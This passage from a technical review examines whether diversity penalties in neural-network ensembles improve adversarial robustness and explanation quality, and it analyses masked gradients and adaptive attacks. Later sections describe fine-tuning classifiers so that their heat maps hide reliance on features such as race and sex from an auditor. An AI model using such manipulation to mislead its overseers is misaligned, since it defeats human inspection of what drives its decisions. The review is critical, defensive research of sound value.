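so its length is 1/√M. To first order, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε changes a member's score by at most ε and the ensemble's by at most ε/√M. Four members halve the effect, but reducing it to a tenth takes 100.

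Most published tests cap the change to each feature at ε instead of capping the perturbation's total length. The worst perturbation then moves every feature by ε, and its first-order effect is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. If the members use disjoint features and this sum is s for each member, the sum for their averaged output is also s, however many members there are. The attacker can alter every member's features at once, so to first order the ensemble is as vulnerable as one member.

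The table gives the largest first-order effect on a two-member ensemble, as a fraction of the largest effect on either member alone.

| Members' gradients | Cosine | Fixed Euclidean length | Fixed change per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The pair (1, 1) and (1, −1) protects better against changes limited per feature than the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), because raising x₂ helps one member and harms the other. Earlier sections treated this kind of pair as false diversity, since both members use both features. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) divides the features cleanly but gives no protection against these changes. A penalty can therefore make members use different evidence without improving this kind of robustness.

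Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out the Euclidean case for k members whose gradients all have length l and meet at the same angle φ. To lower every member's score by δ, a perturbation needs a length of at least

δ√k / (l √((k − 1) cos φ + 1)).

This generalises the same calculation, dividing δ by the length of the average gradient. With three members, the minimum is δ/l when the gradients are aligned and 1.73 δ/l when they are orthogonal. The minimum grows without limit as cos φ approaches −1/(k − 1), the lowest cosine that all pairs of k vectors can share.

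At that lowest value the gradients add up to zero, so the ensemble's score is flat at the input. The score can still change a short distance away, but a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow from the input. Researchers call this obfuscated or masked gradients. A penalty that makes gradients cancel can therefore defeat the attacks used to test it without removing the harmful perturbations.

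The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to fool every member. With three orthogonal members and a majority vote, fooling two is enough, and the minimum perturbation falls from 1.73 to 1.41. If the ensemble averages its members' outputs and one member has a much steeper gradient than the others, the attacker may need to fool only that member to change the average.

Low transfer between members does not prevent black-box attacks made with an outsider's surrogate model. In the earlier example of two identical features and the members (1, 0) and (0, 1), a perturbation to x₁ alone does not affect the second member. But the ensemble's average has the same gradient as a single model trained with weight decay, so any perturbation that an outsider makes for such a surrogate also works on the ensemble.

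### Penalties on gradient direction and size

Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient alignment loss is the last term of

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ + λ log Σ_{a<b} exp(cos(∇J_a, ∇J_b)),

where Jᵢ is the prediction loss of member i and the gradients are with respect to the input. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine among the pairs. Kariyappa and Qureshi set λ to 0.5 and replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. Ordinary ReLU left so many zeros in the input gradients that the penalty gave little training signal.

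They claimed robustness only against black-box attackers, who know the training data and the network design but not the weights. Like the target, the attacker's surrogate was an ensemble of five networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of 20-layer residual networks attacked with a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum. Ensemble adversarial training, the strongest black-box defence in the comparison, trains on perturbed images made with a separate, fixed model.

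| Training | Ordinary images | Attacked, ε = 0.03 | Attacked, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.9% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 66.5% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 74.1% | 47.4% |

The penalty helps a lot at the smaller perturbation size and very little at the larger one, as expected of a method that controls gradients only near the data. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images by almost five points. Some of the gain may not come from the penalty, because Kariyappa and Qureshi added images with random noise to the training data of the diverse ensembles and do not mention doing so for the undefended one.

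Dabouei and colleagues criticised this loss on two grounds. It pushes every cosine towards −1, which more than two members cannot all reach, and they found that training fluctuated as a result. It also leaves the sizes of the gradients alone, so a white-box attacker can go after the steepest member. Their gradient phase and magnitude regularisation adds one term for each problem:

L_div = 2/(k(k − 1)) Σ_{i<j} (cos(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ) + 1/(k − 1))²,

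L_eq = (1/k) Σᵢ (‖∇fᵢ‖ − average length)².

L_div aims for the lowest cosine similarity between gradients that all members can share, and L_eq equalises the gradients' lengths without shrinking them. Without L_eq, a white-box attack on a three-member ensemble fooled 37% of the members on average, or about one in three, which was enough to change the ensemble's prediction.

A three-member ensemble trained with both terms had 64.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.01, compared with 23.1% for a plain ensemble. With four members, the shortest Euclidean perturbation that fooled the ensemble was 2.5 times as long as the shortest one that fooled its most robust member. Four orthogonal gradients would give a factor of 2, and the measured cosines between gradients were slightly negative, which is consistent with the larger factor.

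These figures may overstate robustness, because the penalty is designed to make gradients cancel and the attacks follow gradients. Dabouei and colleagues recognised this problem and also tested with random noise, which needs no gradient, and their ensembles did better than the others. But random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any harmful one.

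### Diversity among wrong answers

Adaptive diversity promoting, which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, makes members disagree about which wrong label is next most likely. For each member k, it removes the correct label from the predicted probabilities and scales what remains to length 1. The resulting vectors form the columns of a matrix M. The loss is

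L = Σₖ ℓₖ − α H(F̄) − β log det(MᵀM),

where ℓₖ is member k's prediction loss and H(F̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction. With two members the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their vectors. The last term thus has the same form as the mutual information derived earlier for local independence, but it compares predictions instead of gradients.

The entropy term is necessary. Pang and colleagues prove that without it, the best solution gives the correct label a probability of 1, as if there were no regulariser. With it, the best probability p for the correct label satisfies

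1/p = (α/K) log(p(L − 1)/(1 − p))

for K members and L labels. Their main experiments used α = 2, K = 3 and L = 10, which gives p ≈ 0.59. Each member would ideally give the correct label 59% and divide the rest equally between three wrong labels, with a different three for each member. This is a drastic reduction in confidence, quite apart from the diversity.

The entropy term may explain much of the reported gain. Under white-box PGD with ten steps and ε = 0.01, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.4% with ordinary training, 43.2% with the entropy term alone and 48.4% with the entropy and diversity terms together. The entropy term alone therefore gave about four-fifths of the improvement, although Pang and colleagues point out that it also increases diversity indirectly. On ordinary images, the ensemble's error fell from 6.8% to 6.6%, but its individual members became slightly less accurate. Training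 took about 10% longer.

Dabouei and colleagues object that ensemble members can disagree about wrong labels and still have gradients that point the same way, so one perturbation fools them all. Black-box tests support this to some extent. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) re-tested adaptive diversity promoting on the reasoning that black-box attacks should fail if the method reduces transfer. Such attacks succeeded in experiments by Huang, Ke and colleagues (2021) for *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles*. PGD perturbations (ε = 0.02) made on ordinary surrogate models of a different design left five-member ensembles on CIFAR-100 with 37.4% accuracy with the regulariser and 34.1% without it.

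### Diversity in hidden layers

Huang and colleagues' method combines a special form of dropout with a penalty on the sum of the cosines between members' loss gradients. The dropout acts on each member's last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons. It sorts these neurons, across all members, into intervals by how strongly they respond, then assigns each member one of the most crowded intervals. A member keeps the neurons in its own interval 90% of the time and any other neuron less than 10% of the time.

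This makes the members' hidden layers look different, but response strength doesn't reliably indicate which input features a neuron uses, because two networks can compute the same feature at different scales.

For three-member ensembles on CIFAR-100, accuracy under white-box PGD at ε = 0.02 was 2.9% for a plain ensemble, 2.5% with the gradient penalty alone, 22.4% with the dropout alone and 29.9% with both. A pass through the training data took 54 seconds for the plain ensemble, 93 with the dropout and 703 with the gradient penalty. The penalty alone therefore made each pass 13 times as long without improving accuracy under this attack.

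In black-box tests, the combined method had 42.8% accuracy against perturbations from ordinary surrogates and 77.6% against perturbations from surrogates trained with the same defence. The second attack was weaker even though it should represent a better-informed attacker. Evidently the defence makes a surrogate hard to attack and therefore a bad source of perturbations. An informed attacker would use an ordinary surrogate instead, so 42.8% is the more relevant figure. That figure could still be too high, because the plain ensemble's accuracy fell from 34.1% to 3.9% when the surrogate had a design closer to its own, and Huang and colleagues do not report the corresponding attack on the defended ensemble.

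*DVERGE* (2020) uses hidden layers differently, by training each member on the other members' weaknesses. Take a photograph of a cat and alter it very slightly until one of member j's hidden layers responds as if to a ship. Member i then has to label the altered photograph "cat". In the notation of *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), somewhat simplified, member i minimises

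Σ_{j≠i} E[ℓ(hᵢ(x̃ⱼ), y)],

where hᵢ is member i, x̃ⱼ is the photograph altered to mislead member j, y is its true label and E averages over photographs and layers. The original loss also included the usual prediction loss on unaltered images, which the practical version leaves out.

DVERGE trains member i to ignore the faint patterns that mislead member j. Its loss depends on predictions for altered images. It doesn't directly reward different gradients, and making gradients cancel at the training points can't satisfy it. DVERGE is therefore related to adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations made against itself.

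### Orthogonal gradients are not enough

The first-order argument ignores how quickly a member's gradient changes. Suppose two members have scores

F = 1 − 10x₁ and G = 1 + 10x₂ − 100x₁².

At x₁ = x₂ = 0, both scores are 1 and the gradients, (−10, 0) and (0, 10), are orthogonal. An attacker using only F raises x₁ to 0.11. F falls to −0.1 and G falls to −0.21, so a perturbation made for F also changes G's prediction. If the coefficient 100 were 10, G would be 0.88 and its prediction would not change.

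*TRS* turns this into a theorem. Let S be the largest cosine between two members' loss gradients, B the greatest length of either gradient, and β the fastest rate at which either gradient can change as the input moves. A member with a small β is smooth. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, with perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε, the probability of transfer is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²],

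provided the denominator is positive. ξ_F and ξ_G are the members' average losses on ordinary data, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either member gives to the attacker's chosen label on an unperturbed input.

The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. To first order, the best direction for an attacker who wants to harm both members equally is midway between their gradients. When the gradients are orthogonal, that direction keeps 71% of the effect on each member, the same 1/√2 as in the averaging calculation.

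Orthogonality by itself makes a large difference to the bound only in a narrow range of member smoothness, and none once the members are rough enough. With ξ_F + ξ_G = 0.1, ℓ_min = 5 and εB = 1, the bound for perfectly smooth members (β = 0) is 3.3% if their gradients are aligned and 3.0% if they are orthogonal. At βε² = 2.9, the bound is 100% for aligned gradients and about 25% for orthogonal ones. At βε² = 3.5, the denominator is negative in both cases and the theorem gives no guarantee.

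The theorem also defines S as the maximum over all possible inputs and labels, whereas a penalty acts only at the training points. A companion theorem gives a lower bound on transfer. This bound rises as the gradients become more alike and is tighter for smoother members.

The training method of the same name, TRS, penalises both quantities. For each pair of members it adds

λ_a |cos(∇ℓ_F, ∇ℓ_G)| + λ_b max (‖∇ℓ_F‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G‖),

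where the maximum is over all inputs within a small distance of the training example. The absolute value makes right angles the target, as the square does in the squared-cosine penalty. The second term searches the neighbourhood for the steepest point and flattens it. This takes an inner loop of gradient steps, much like the search for a perturbation in adversarial training.

### What stronger attacks did to the early results

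In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including adaptive diversity promoting, and circumvented all of them. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The original papers had also tried to use such attacks.

*TRS* then re-tested several ensemble defences together, using 50 attack steps instead of the ten used by Pang and colleagues and by Dabouei and colleagues. The table shows white-box accuracy. The last three rows are versions of the TRS method: the cosine term alone, the cosine term with a penalty on gradient length at the training points only, and the full method.

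| Ensemble | MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive diversity promoting | 71.7% | 4.5% | 58.8% | 9.0% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 35.7% | 4.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| DVERGE | 95.8% | 69.2% | 63.8% | 37.1% |
| Cosine term alone | 66.2% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine and gradient length | 91.2% | 73.4% | 35.8% | 15.7% |
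| TRS | 95.6% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 50.5% |

The original paper on adaptive diversity promoting claimed accuracies of 82.8% on MNIST and 48.4% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at the same values of ε. Under an elastic-net attack, which keeps the total change small instead of limiting each pixel, the method's accuracy on MNIST was 89.5% in the original paper and 0% in the re-test. The result for the gradient alignment loss is less damning, because Kariyappa and Qureshi never claimed white-box robustness.

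Of the methods in the table, the cosine term alone is the closest to the main penalty in local independence training. It gave no protection against PGD, and an ordinary boosted ensemble did marginally better, at 2.1% on CIFAR-10. But under the single-step FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, the cosine term scored higher than the full TRS method (56.1% against 44.2%), so testing with FGSM alone would have favoured the wrong defence.

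The two defences that held up best both train on points near each example. DVERGE uses altered images, and TRS searches for the steepest nearby point. Penalising gradient lengths in the neighbourhood of the training points, instead of at the points themselves, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 15.7% to 50.5%. *TRS* attributes its success to both terms of its regulariser, but the smoothness term is clearly the indispensable one.

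TRS also has limits. Doubling ε to 0.02 on CIFAR-10 reduced its accuracy under PGD to 15.1%, and the strongest elastic-net attack on MNIST reduced it to 1.4%. Those figures come from the researchers who designed TRS, and designers seldom break their own defences. The re-test did not include gradient phase and magnitude regularisation or the diversified dropout.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

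Adversarial training is the natural alternative to diversity regularisers, since it targets adversarial robustness directly and needs only one network. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), it performs poorly in absolute terms but is one of the few defences that keep any advantage under adaptive attacks.

The ensemble papers compare adversarial training with diversity penalties. In Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a three-member ensemble with PGD-based adversarial training scored 44.1% under PGD at ε = 0.02. The dropout and gradient penalty together scored 29.9%, and adding the dropout to adversarial training raised its score to 51.0%. In Pang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, adversarial training scored 32.8%, their regulariser scored 30.4%, and the combination scored 36.2%. The regulariser alone scored only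 0.1% at that ε in the re-test, so the benefit of combining the two also needs checking with a stronger attack.

Dabouei and colleagues report a different ranking. Under the same attack, adversarial training scored 32.1%, their regulariser alone scored more than 46%, and the two combined scored 57.7%. The regulariser alone involves no training on perturbed images, so a true 14-point lead over adversarial training would be remarkable. Masked gradients are a more likely explanation unless the lead also holds under attacks designed for the method.

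The diversity penalties do not clearly require less compute than adversarial training. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient computations per training step, so it takes about 11 times as much compute as ordinary training. Huang and colleagues' gradient penalty was slower still, but gradient penalties can require much less compute, as in local independence training and FoRDE.

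Anyone who needs adversarial robustness should therefore start with adversarial training, and add a diversity term only if it raises accuracy under attacks on the whole ensemble. Those attacks should run until further steps no longer lower accuracy. They should also include perturbations computed on ordinary surrogate models, because these can't be blocked by gradients cancelling within the ensemble. If a surrogate's perturbations fool the ensemble more often than a white-box attack of the same size, the white-box attack is failing and its result is weak evidence of robustness.

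## Faithfulness and stability of the explanations

Masked gradients mislead attackers, and they also mislead people who use gradients to explain a model. If the members' gradients cancel at an input, a heat map made from the ensemble's gradient is blank for that input, whatever features the ensemble relies on. Claims that diversity improves explanations therefore need tests as strict as those for robustness. These claims also need to be distinguished from one another, because a "better" explanation can mean one that matches the model more closely (faithfulness), one that stays the same after retraining (stability), or one that shows every feature that could predict the label (completeness).

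A faithful explanation shows which features a model uses, while a complete one shows every feature in the data that determines the label. If two features each determine the label and a network uses only one, a faithful explanation of that network must omit the other. Explanations can be both faithful and complete only if the model uses both features, or if several models together use both and the reader sees an explanation of each.

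### Which of these diversity could improve

Suppose two features each determine the label and are equally easy to learn. An ordinary network relies on one of them at random, so its shares are (1, 0) or (0, 1). A successful penalty makes two members rely on different features. The table assumes linear members with equal weights and uses the gradient of each ensemble's average output as its explanation.

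| Model | Standard deviation of x₁'s share between training runs | Chance that both features appear |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.50 | 0% |
| Plain pair | 0.35 | 50% |
| Ten plain members | 0.16 | 99.8% |
| Pair with a successful penalty | 0 | 100% |

The gradient of a linear model is exact, so all four explanations are faithful and the penalty cannot improve on that. It does improve stability, because the members' differences cancel. Let one member's share vary between runs with variance σ², and let c be the correlation between the deviations of two members of the same ensemble. The average of M members then has variance

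σ² (1 + (M − 1)c) / M.

Independent seeds give c = 0. In the penalised pair, one member uses x₁ whenever the other uses x₂, so c = −1 and the variance is zero. Ten unpenalised members get fairly close to zero variance but take more training.

If ordinary training already uses both features, the diversity penalty brings no benefit. In the earlier linear example with weight decay, every plain member has weights (½, ½), which is both stable and complete. Replacing the weight decay with a diversity penalty could give average weights of (7/6, −1/6) in one run and (½, ½) in the next.

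If x₁ is much easier to learn than x₂, every plain network uses x₁ and every explanation is (1, 0). That explanation is faithful and perfectly stable, but it omits x₂. Agreement between seeds is therefore not evidence that a model has found all the useful features. A diversity penalty can improve completeness most in this situation.

There is no comparable reason to expect the penalty to make explanations more faithful, since it changes the model being explained rather than the explanation method. Averaging can help a little when the members' outputs contain small, steep ripples like the sine wave described earlier. With 25 members and independent ripples, averaging cuts the ripple's typical slope to a fifth, but a plain ensemble has the same benefit.

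Stability can also rise enormously with almost no gain in faithfulness. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, move step by step from a black image to the real one and divide each change in the model's score among the pixels. If gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i, that pixel's portion is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

A very large τ would give every pixel the same share of the attribution, so the explanation would be very stable but wouldn't show which pixels matter. With the recommended τ, attributions were on average about 47 times as stable under small input changes as those of the next-best method. On tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance, the average lead was 0.44%.

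### What the gradient of an ensemble describes

The right explanation depends on what the members average. If they average their log-odds F₁, …, F_M, the ensemble's gradient is simply the mean of the members' gradients:

∇F̄ = (1/M) Σₘ ∇Fₘ.

If they average their probabilities pₘ instead, the chain rule brings in the slope of the probability curve, p(1 − p):

∇p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(1 − pₘ) ∇Fₘ.

A member at p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, while a member at p = 0.99 has a weight of 0.0099, about 1/25 as much. The explanation can therefore nearly omit the most confident member, even though that member may have determined the prediction.

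For example, suppose member A has log-odds of 4.6x₁ and member B has log-odds of 4.6x₂. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, A's probability is 0.99 and B's is 0.61. The table shows x₁'s share of the explanation under different measures. The last column comes from setting each feature to zero in turn and comparing how much the ensemble's output changes.

| What the members average | Gradient | Gradient times feature value | Setting each feature to zero |
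|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 50% | 91% | 91% |
| Probabilities | 4% | 29% | 81% |

With averaged probabilities, the gradient gives x₁ a 4% share, although x₁ accounts for most of the output. The gradient is correct about small changes, because A's probability hardly changes when x₁ changes slightly, but it is a poor guide to what produced the prediction. Converting the averaged probability back to log-odds doesn't change the shares, because it multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same number.

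A practitioner also cannot predict with averaged probabilities and explain the averaged log-odds, because these are different models. If three members give probabilities of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, the average probability is 0.46 and the ensemble predicts the negative label. The average log-odds are 0.61, which would give the positive label. Someone who wants to explain an ensemble with gradients should therefore average log-odds for its predictions too. Otherwise, removal tests on the ensemble are safer.

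The choice probably matters more for diverse ensembles, whose members are more likely to differ in confidence on the same input. It also matters whether the average keeps the gradients' signs. If two members have large weights of opposite sign that cancel on an input, as in the unused-input example, the ensemble ignores that input. Averaging the signed gradients correctly gives zero, but averaging their absolute values would make the ensemble appear to rely heavily on the input.

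### Overlapping measurements in intensive care

The best practical evidence for completeness comes from the intensive-care study by Ross and colleagues, in which networks predict death in hospital from laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics. The researchers plotted how each ensemble member's input gradients varied across patients, then discussed the plots with two intensive-care clinicians.

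Ordinary networks consistently predicted higher risk for older patients and those with higher blood urea nitrogen, and lower risk for those with greater weight or urine output. They also associated higher creatinine with slightly lower risk, which confused the clinicians because high creatinine, like high blood urea nitrogen, is a sign of kidney failure. When Ross and colleagues trained two members with the diversity penalty, one associated higher creatinine with higher risk, and the two roughly divided the other main features between them. By comparing the two, the clinicians saw that creatinine overlaps with blood urea nitrogen and urine output as evidence of organ problems.

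Overlap between features can easily give a weight a confusing sign. If two standardised measurements nearly coincide, weights of 1.2 and −0.2 predict almost as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The negative weight describes how the prediction changes when its measurement rises and the other stays fixed, which is rare in patients.

The ordinary network's explanation may therefore have been perfectly faithful. The clinicians gained another accurate model to compare with that network, and so a more complete picture of the data. The more plausible sign isn't necessarily the more accurate one. Low creatinine can also reflect muscle loss, so a negative association at a given level of blood urea nitrogen could be real.

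Ross and colleagues also compared five-member ensembles trained on only 1,000 cases. Members of the plain ensemble had similar gradient distributions, as did members trained with negative correlation learning. Bagging produced slightly more variety, and only the members trained with the gradient penalty differed substantially. When they averaged the gradients of those five members, the resulting distributions resembled those of a model trained on the full dataset in both shape and scale. They suggest this may explain the method's better predictions from the small training set.

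The resemblance is visual, and they plotted no such average for the plain ensemble, so averaging alone might account for some of it. The plots also pool all patients, so two models could have the same distribution of creatinine gradients and still disagree about every patient. At best, the result suggests that diverse members together recover some of what a model would learn from a larger dataset, which is different from showing that the explanations are faithful or stable between seeds.

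In two-member ensembles on the small dataset, each member's own AUC fell steadily as the penalty grew. A strong penalty gives a reader who examines the members separately more contrast between them, but the explanations describe worse models.

### How much explanations change between seeds

There is better quantitative evidence on stability. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the random seed. They drew 24 networks per dataset and compared the input gradients of all 276 pairs on the same test examples. For each pair, they measured the overlap between the five most important features and the rank correlation, which is 1 when the features have the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. As a baseline, they compared one network's gradients on different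 examples.

| Dataset | Top-five overlap, different seeds | Top-five overlap, baseline | Rank correlation, different seeds | Rank correlation, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 27% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Adult income | 83% | 46% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Seizure | 12% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin dosing | 67% | 37% | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese credit | 76% | 55% | 0.75 | 0.35 |

On the German credit data, two networks share on average 1.35 of their five most important features. An applicant who asked why the bank refused a loan could get a largely different answer after routine retraining. Leaving one example out of the training set, and changing nothing else, lowered the rank correlation to 0.59 on this dataset. It stayed above 0.9 on the income, warfarin and Taiwanese credit data.

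The seizure result looks even worse, because the top-five lists from two seeds for the same recording agree hardly better than one network's lists for different recordings, even though the networks are over 97% accurate. But the inputs are 178 successive measurements of brain activity, and neighbouring ones probably carry similar information, so networks that rely on the same stretch of the signal could have quite different top-five lists.

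Grouping related inputs before comparing explanations should reduce this problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) divides attribution maps into image regions and correlates the regions' scores between models. These correlations were stable across seeds for two standard image networks, even though attribution maps can vary with the seed.

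Explanations should also be more stable when the data allow only one explanation. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) tests this with 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes that differ by only one word. Explanations from retrained language models agreed almost perfectly, and shuffling the words lowered the agreement only slightly. Much of the disagreement on richer data may therefore arise because several features are usable and different networks rely on different ones.

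Plain ensembling makes a large difference. Black and colleagues report that averaging members' gradients doubled the agreement on key measures, averaged over datasets. A simple model shows why. Let each network's gradient be a pattern common to all seeds plus independent noise, and let r be the correlation between two networks. Averaging M members divides the noise variance by M, so the correlation between two separately trained ensembles is

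r_M = Mr / (1 + (M − 1)r).

If r is 0.25, the correlation is 0.63 between two ensembles of five and 0.83 between two ensembles of fifteen. Because increasing ensemble size alone raises the correlation, anyone who claims that a diversity penalty stabilises explanations should compare the penalised ensemble with a plain one of the same size. Neither Black and colleagues nor Ross and colleagues made that comparison.

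The selective ensembles that Black and colleagues propose also abstain when the members' vote is too close. They make a prediction only if tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided no more than 5% of the time. With ten members and two labels, at least nine must agree. Five-member ensembles abstained on every case, since five coin tosses all match 6.25% of the time and even a unanimous vote therefore falls short. Ten-member ensembles abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and 3–6% of cases elsewhere. Whenever two of these ensembles both made a prediction, they agreed. Abstaining also made the explanations more consistent, especially on the German credit data, by leaving out unstable cases.

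These averaged explanations use the mean of the members' gradients, so they describe the members' average score rather than the majority vote that makes the predictions. The average score and the vote can favour different labels. The vote's own gradient is zero nearly everywhere, because almost no tiny change to the input alters the vote. The averaged explanations are more stable, but only a removal test on the vote itself could show how faithful they are.

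### Attention weights that affect the prediction

The strongest evidence that diversity can improve faithfulness concerns the parts of a single network. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, studied networks that read a text word by word. After each word, the network produces a hidden state hₜ, a vector that depends on that word and on the words before it. An attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum

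c = Σₜ αₜhₜ.

A high weight doesn't show that a word is important if the hidden states are nearly the same, though people often read the weights that way. Suppose two hidden states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give c = (1, 0.08), and swapping them gives (1, −0.08), so the prediction will probably not change. If the hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes c from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

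Mohankumar and colleagues measured the similarity of the hidden states by their conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all of them. In ordinary networks it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 on 12 datasets, well above the level for random vectors. They then trained networks to minimise

L = −p(y) + λ · conicity,

where p(y) is the probability of the correct answer and λ was 0.5 for most datasets. On IMDB film reviews, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 while accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. The largest loss was on questions about CNN news articles, where accuracy dropped from 63.1% to 58.2%.

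The erasure test deletes hidden states in order of attention, highest first, until the prediction changes. In several datasets, the ordinary networks kept their prediction until a large fraction of the states had been deleted, so states with low attention still mattered. The penalised networks changed their prediction much sooner. This gain did not appear on every task. On question answering, ordinary networks already changed their prediction quickly because their attention fell mostly on the answer words. On paraphrase detection, the change came late because the task requires the whole sentence.

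In the permutation test, Mohankumar and colleagues randomly shuffled the attention weights. This changed the outputs of the penalised networks considerably, but on several datasets it changed those of ordinary networks only slightly. The result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because the penalty makes the hidden states different, which almost guarantees that shuffling the weights will change the output. A network could pass the test and still give high weights to unimportant states.

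Both tests also act on hidden states, which carry information about earlier words. Deleting the state for "terrible" doesn't remove information about that word from later states. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also trained a separate network to find short sets of words from which the classifier could still predict accurately. On the film reviews, these words received 47% of the attention in the ordinary network and 76% in the penalised one, although the penalised network's sets were shorter. This is better evidence for faithfulness, since it concerns the words themselves.

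Two further comparisons give weaker evidence of faithfulness. Attention agreed better with input gradients on most datasets. On Yelp reviews, for example, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79, but it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Gradients are only a proxy for reliance, so agreement with them can't confirm faithfulness. Human judges preferred the new attention maps in 62–99% of the examples where they expressed a preference, depending on the dataset. They had only the text and the prediction to judge which map explained the prediction better, so their votes measure plausibility.

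The penalty helped because attention weights multiply the hidden states directly, so changing the weights affects the output more when the states differ. Diversity among ensemble members doesn't improve input gradients in this way, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny input changes equally exactly whether or not the members differ. The closest parallel is identifying which member contributed most to an ensemble's prediction, which is informative only if the members use different evidence.

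### When training changes the gradients and little else

The main objection to using gradient penalties for explanation is that training may change the gradients while the model's behaviour stays the same. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, set out to do exactly this. They took image classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained them further with the loss

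L = L_C + λL_F,

where L_C is the ordinary classification loss and L_F measures the distance between the current explanations and the misleading ones they wanted. One version made heat maps highlight the frame of every image. Another swapped the explanations for elephants and fire engines. Accuracy fell by about 2%, and the false heat maps appeared throughout the validation set. Manipulating one explanation method also changed the results of others, so a second kind of heat map is a weak check on the first.

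In a smaller example, the explanation for a network that predicted income initially gave race and sex high importance. After the manipulation, neither feature appeared important, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. Equal accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the network still used race and sex. The only way to test that is to change them in the input and check whether the prediction changes, so a regulator with only the heat map could not tell.

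Another version of L_F shrinks the explanation scores of the pixels that the original network ranked highest. The diversity penalty has its origins in a nearly identical training term. "Find another explanation", the sequential search described earlier, shrinks the gradients at the entries that earlier networks ranked highest. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez wanted the network to use other evidence, while Heo and colleagues wanted to hide the evidence it was using, but a network can reduce either term in either way. Training from scratch may favour a real change, because a new network has no existing solution to keep while its explanation changes. Still, the evidence of a real change on the digits with grey squares was that accuracy recovered when the squares became random.

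Black and colleagues proved that a classifier's labels put little constraint on its gradients. For any classifier with two labels and any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g, there is a second classifier that agrees with the first on every input's label but has the gradients of g everywhere outside a thin band around the decision boundary. The proof builds it by adding a constant that makes g positive wherever the label is +1, and subtracting one that makes g negative wherever the label is −1. Constants don't change gradients, so only the band between the regions needs any adjustment.

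A similar construction defeats the diversity penalty. Let x₁ equal the label, +1 or −1, and let two members have log-odds

F = 5 tanh(10x₁) + 0.01x₂ and G = 5 tanh(10x₁) + 0.01x₃.

The tanh curve is practically flat at every training point, so the gradients are almost exactly (0, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0, 0.01), and their squared cosine is essentially zero. Measured by gradient share, x₂ gets more than 99.9% of the credit in one member and x₃ gets more than 99.9% in the other. But x₁ determines both members' predictions, and randomising it lowers their accuracy to 50%. Standardising the inputs can't fix this, because x₂ and x₃ may vary as much as any other feature. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so slopes of 0.01 are enough to bring it close to zero while barely raising the prediction loss.

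Training may not find such a solution. But heat maps that highlight different features are no better evidence that a gradient penalty worked than a low cosine similarity is.

### Mixed results from regularising explanations

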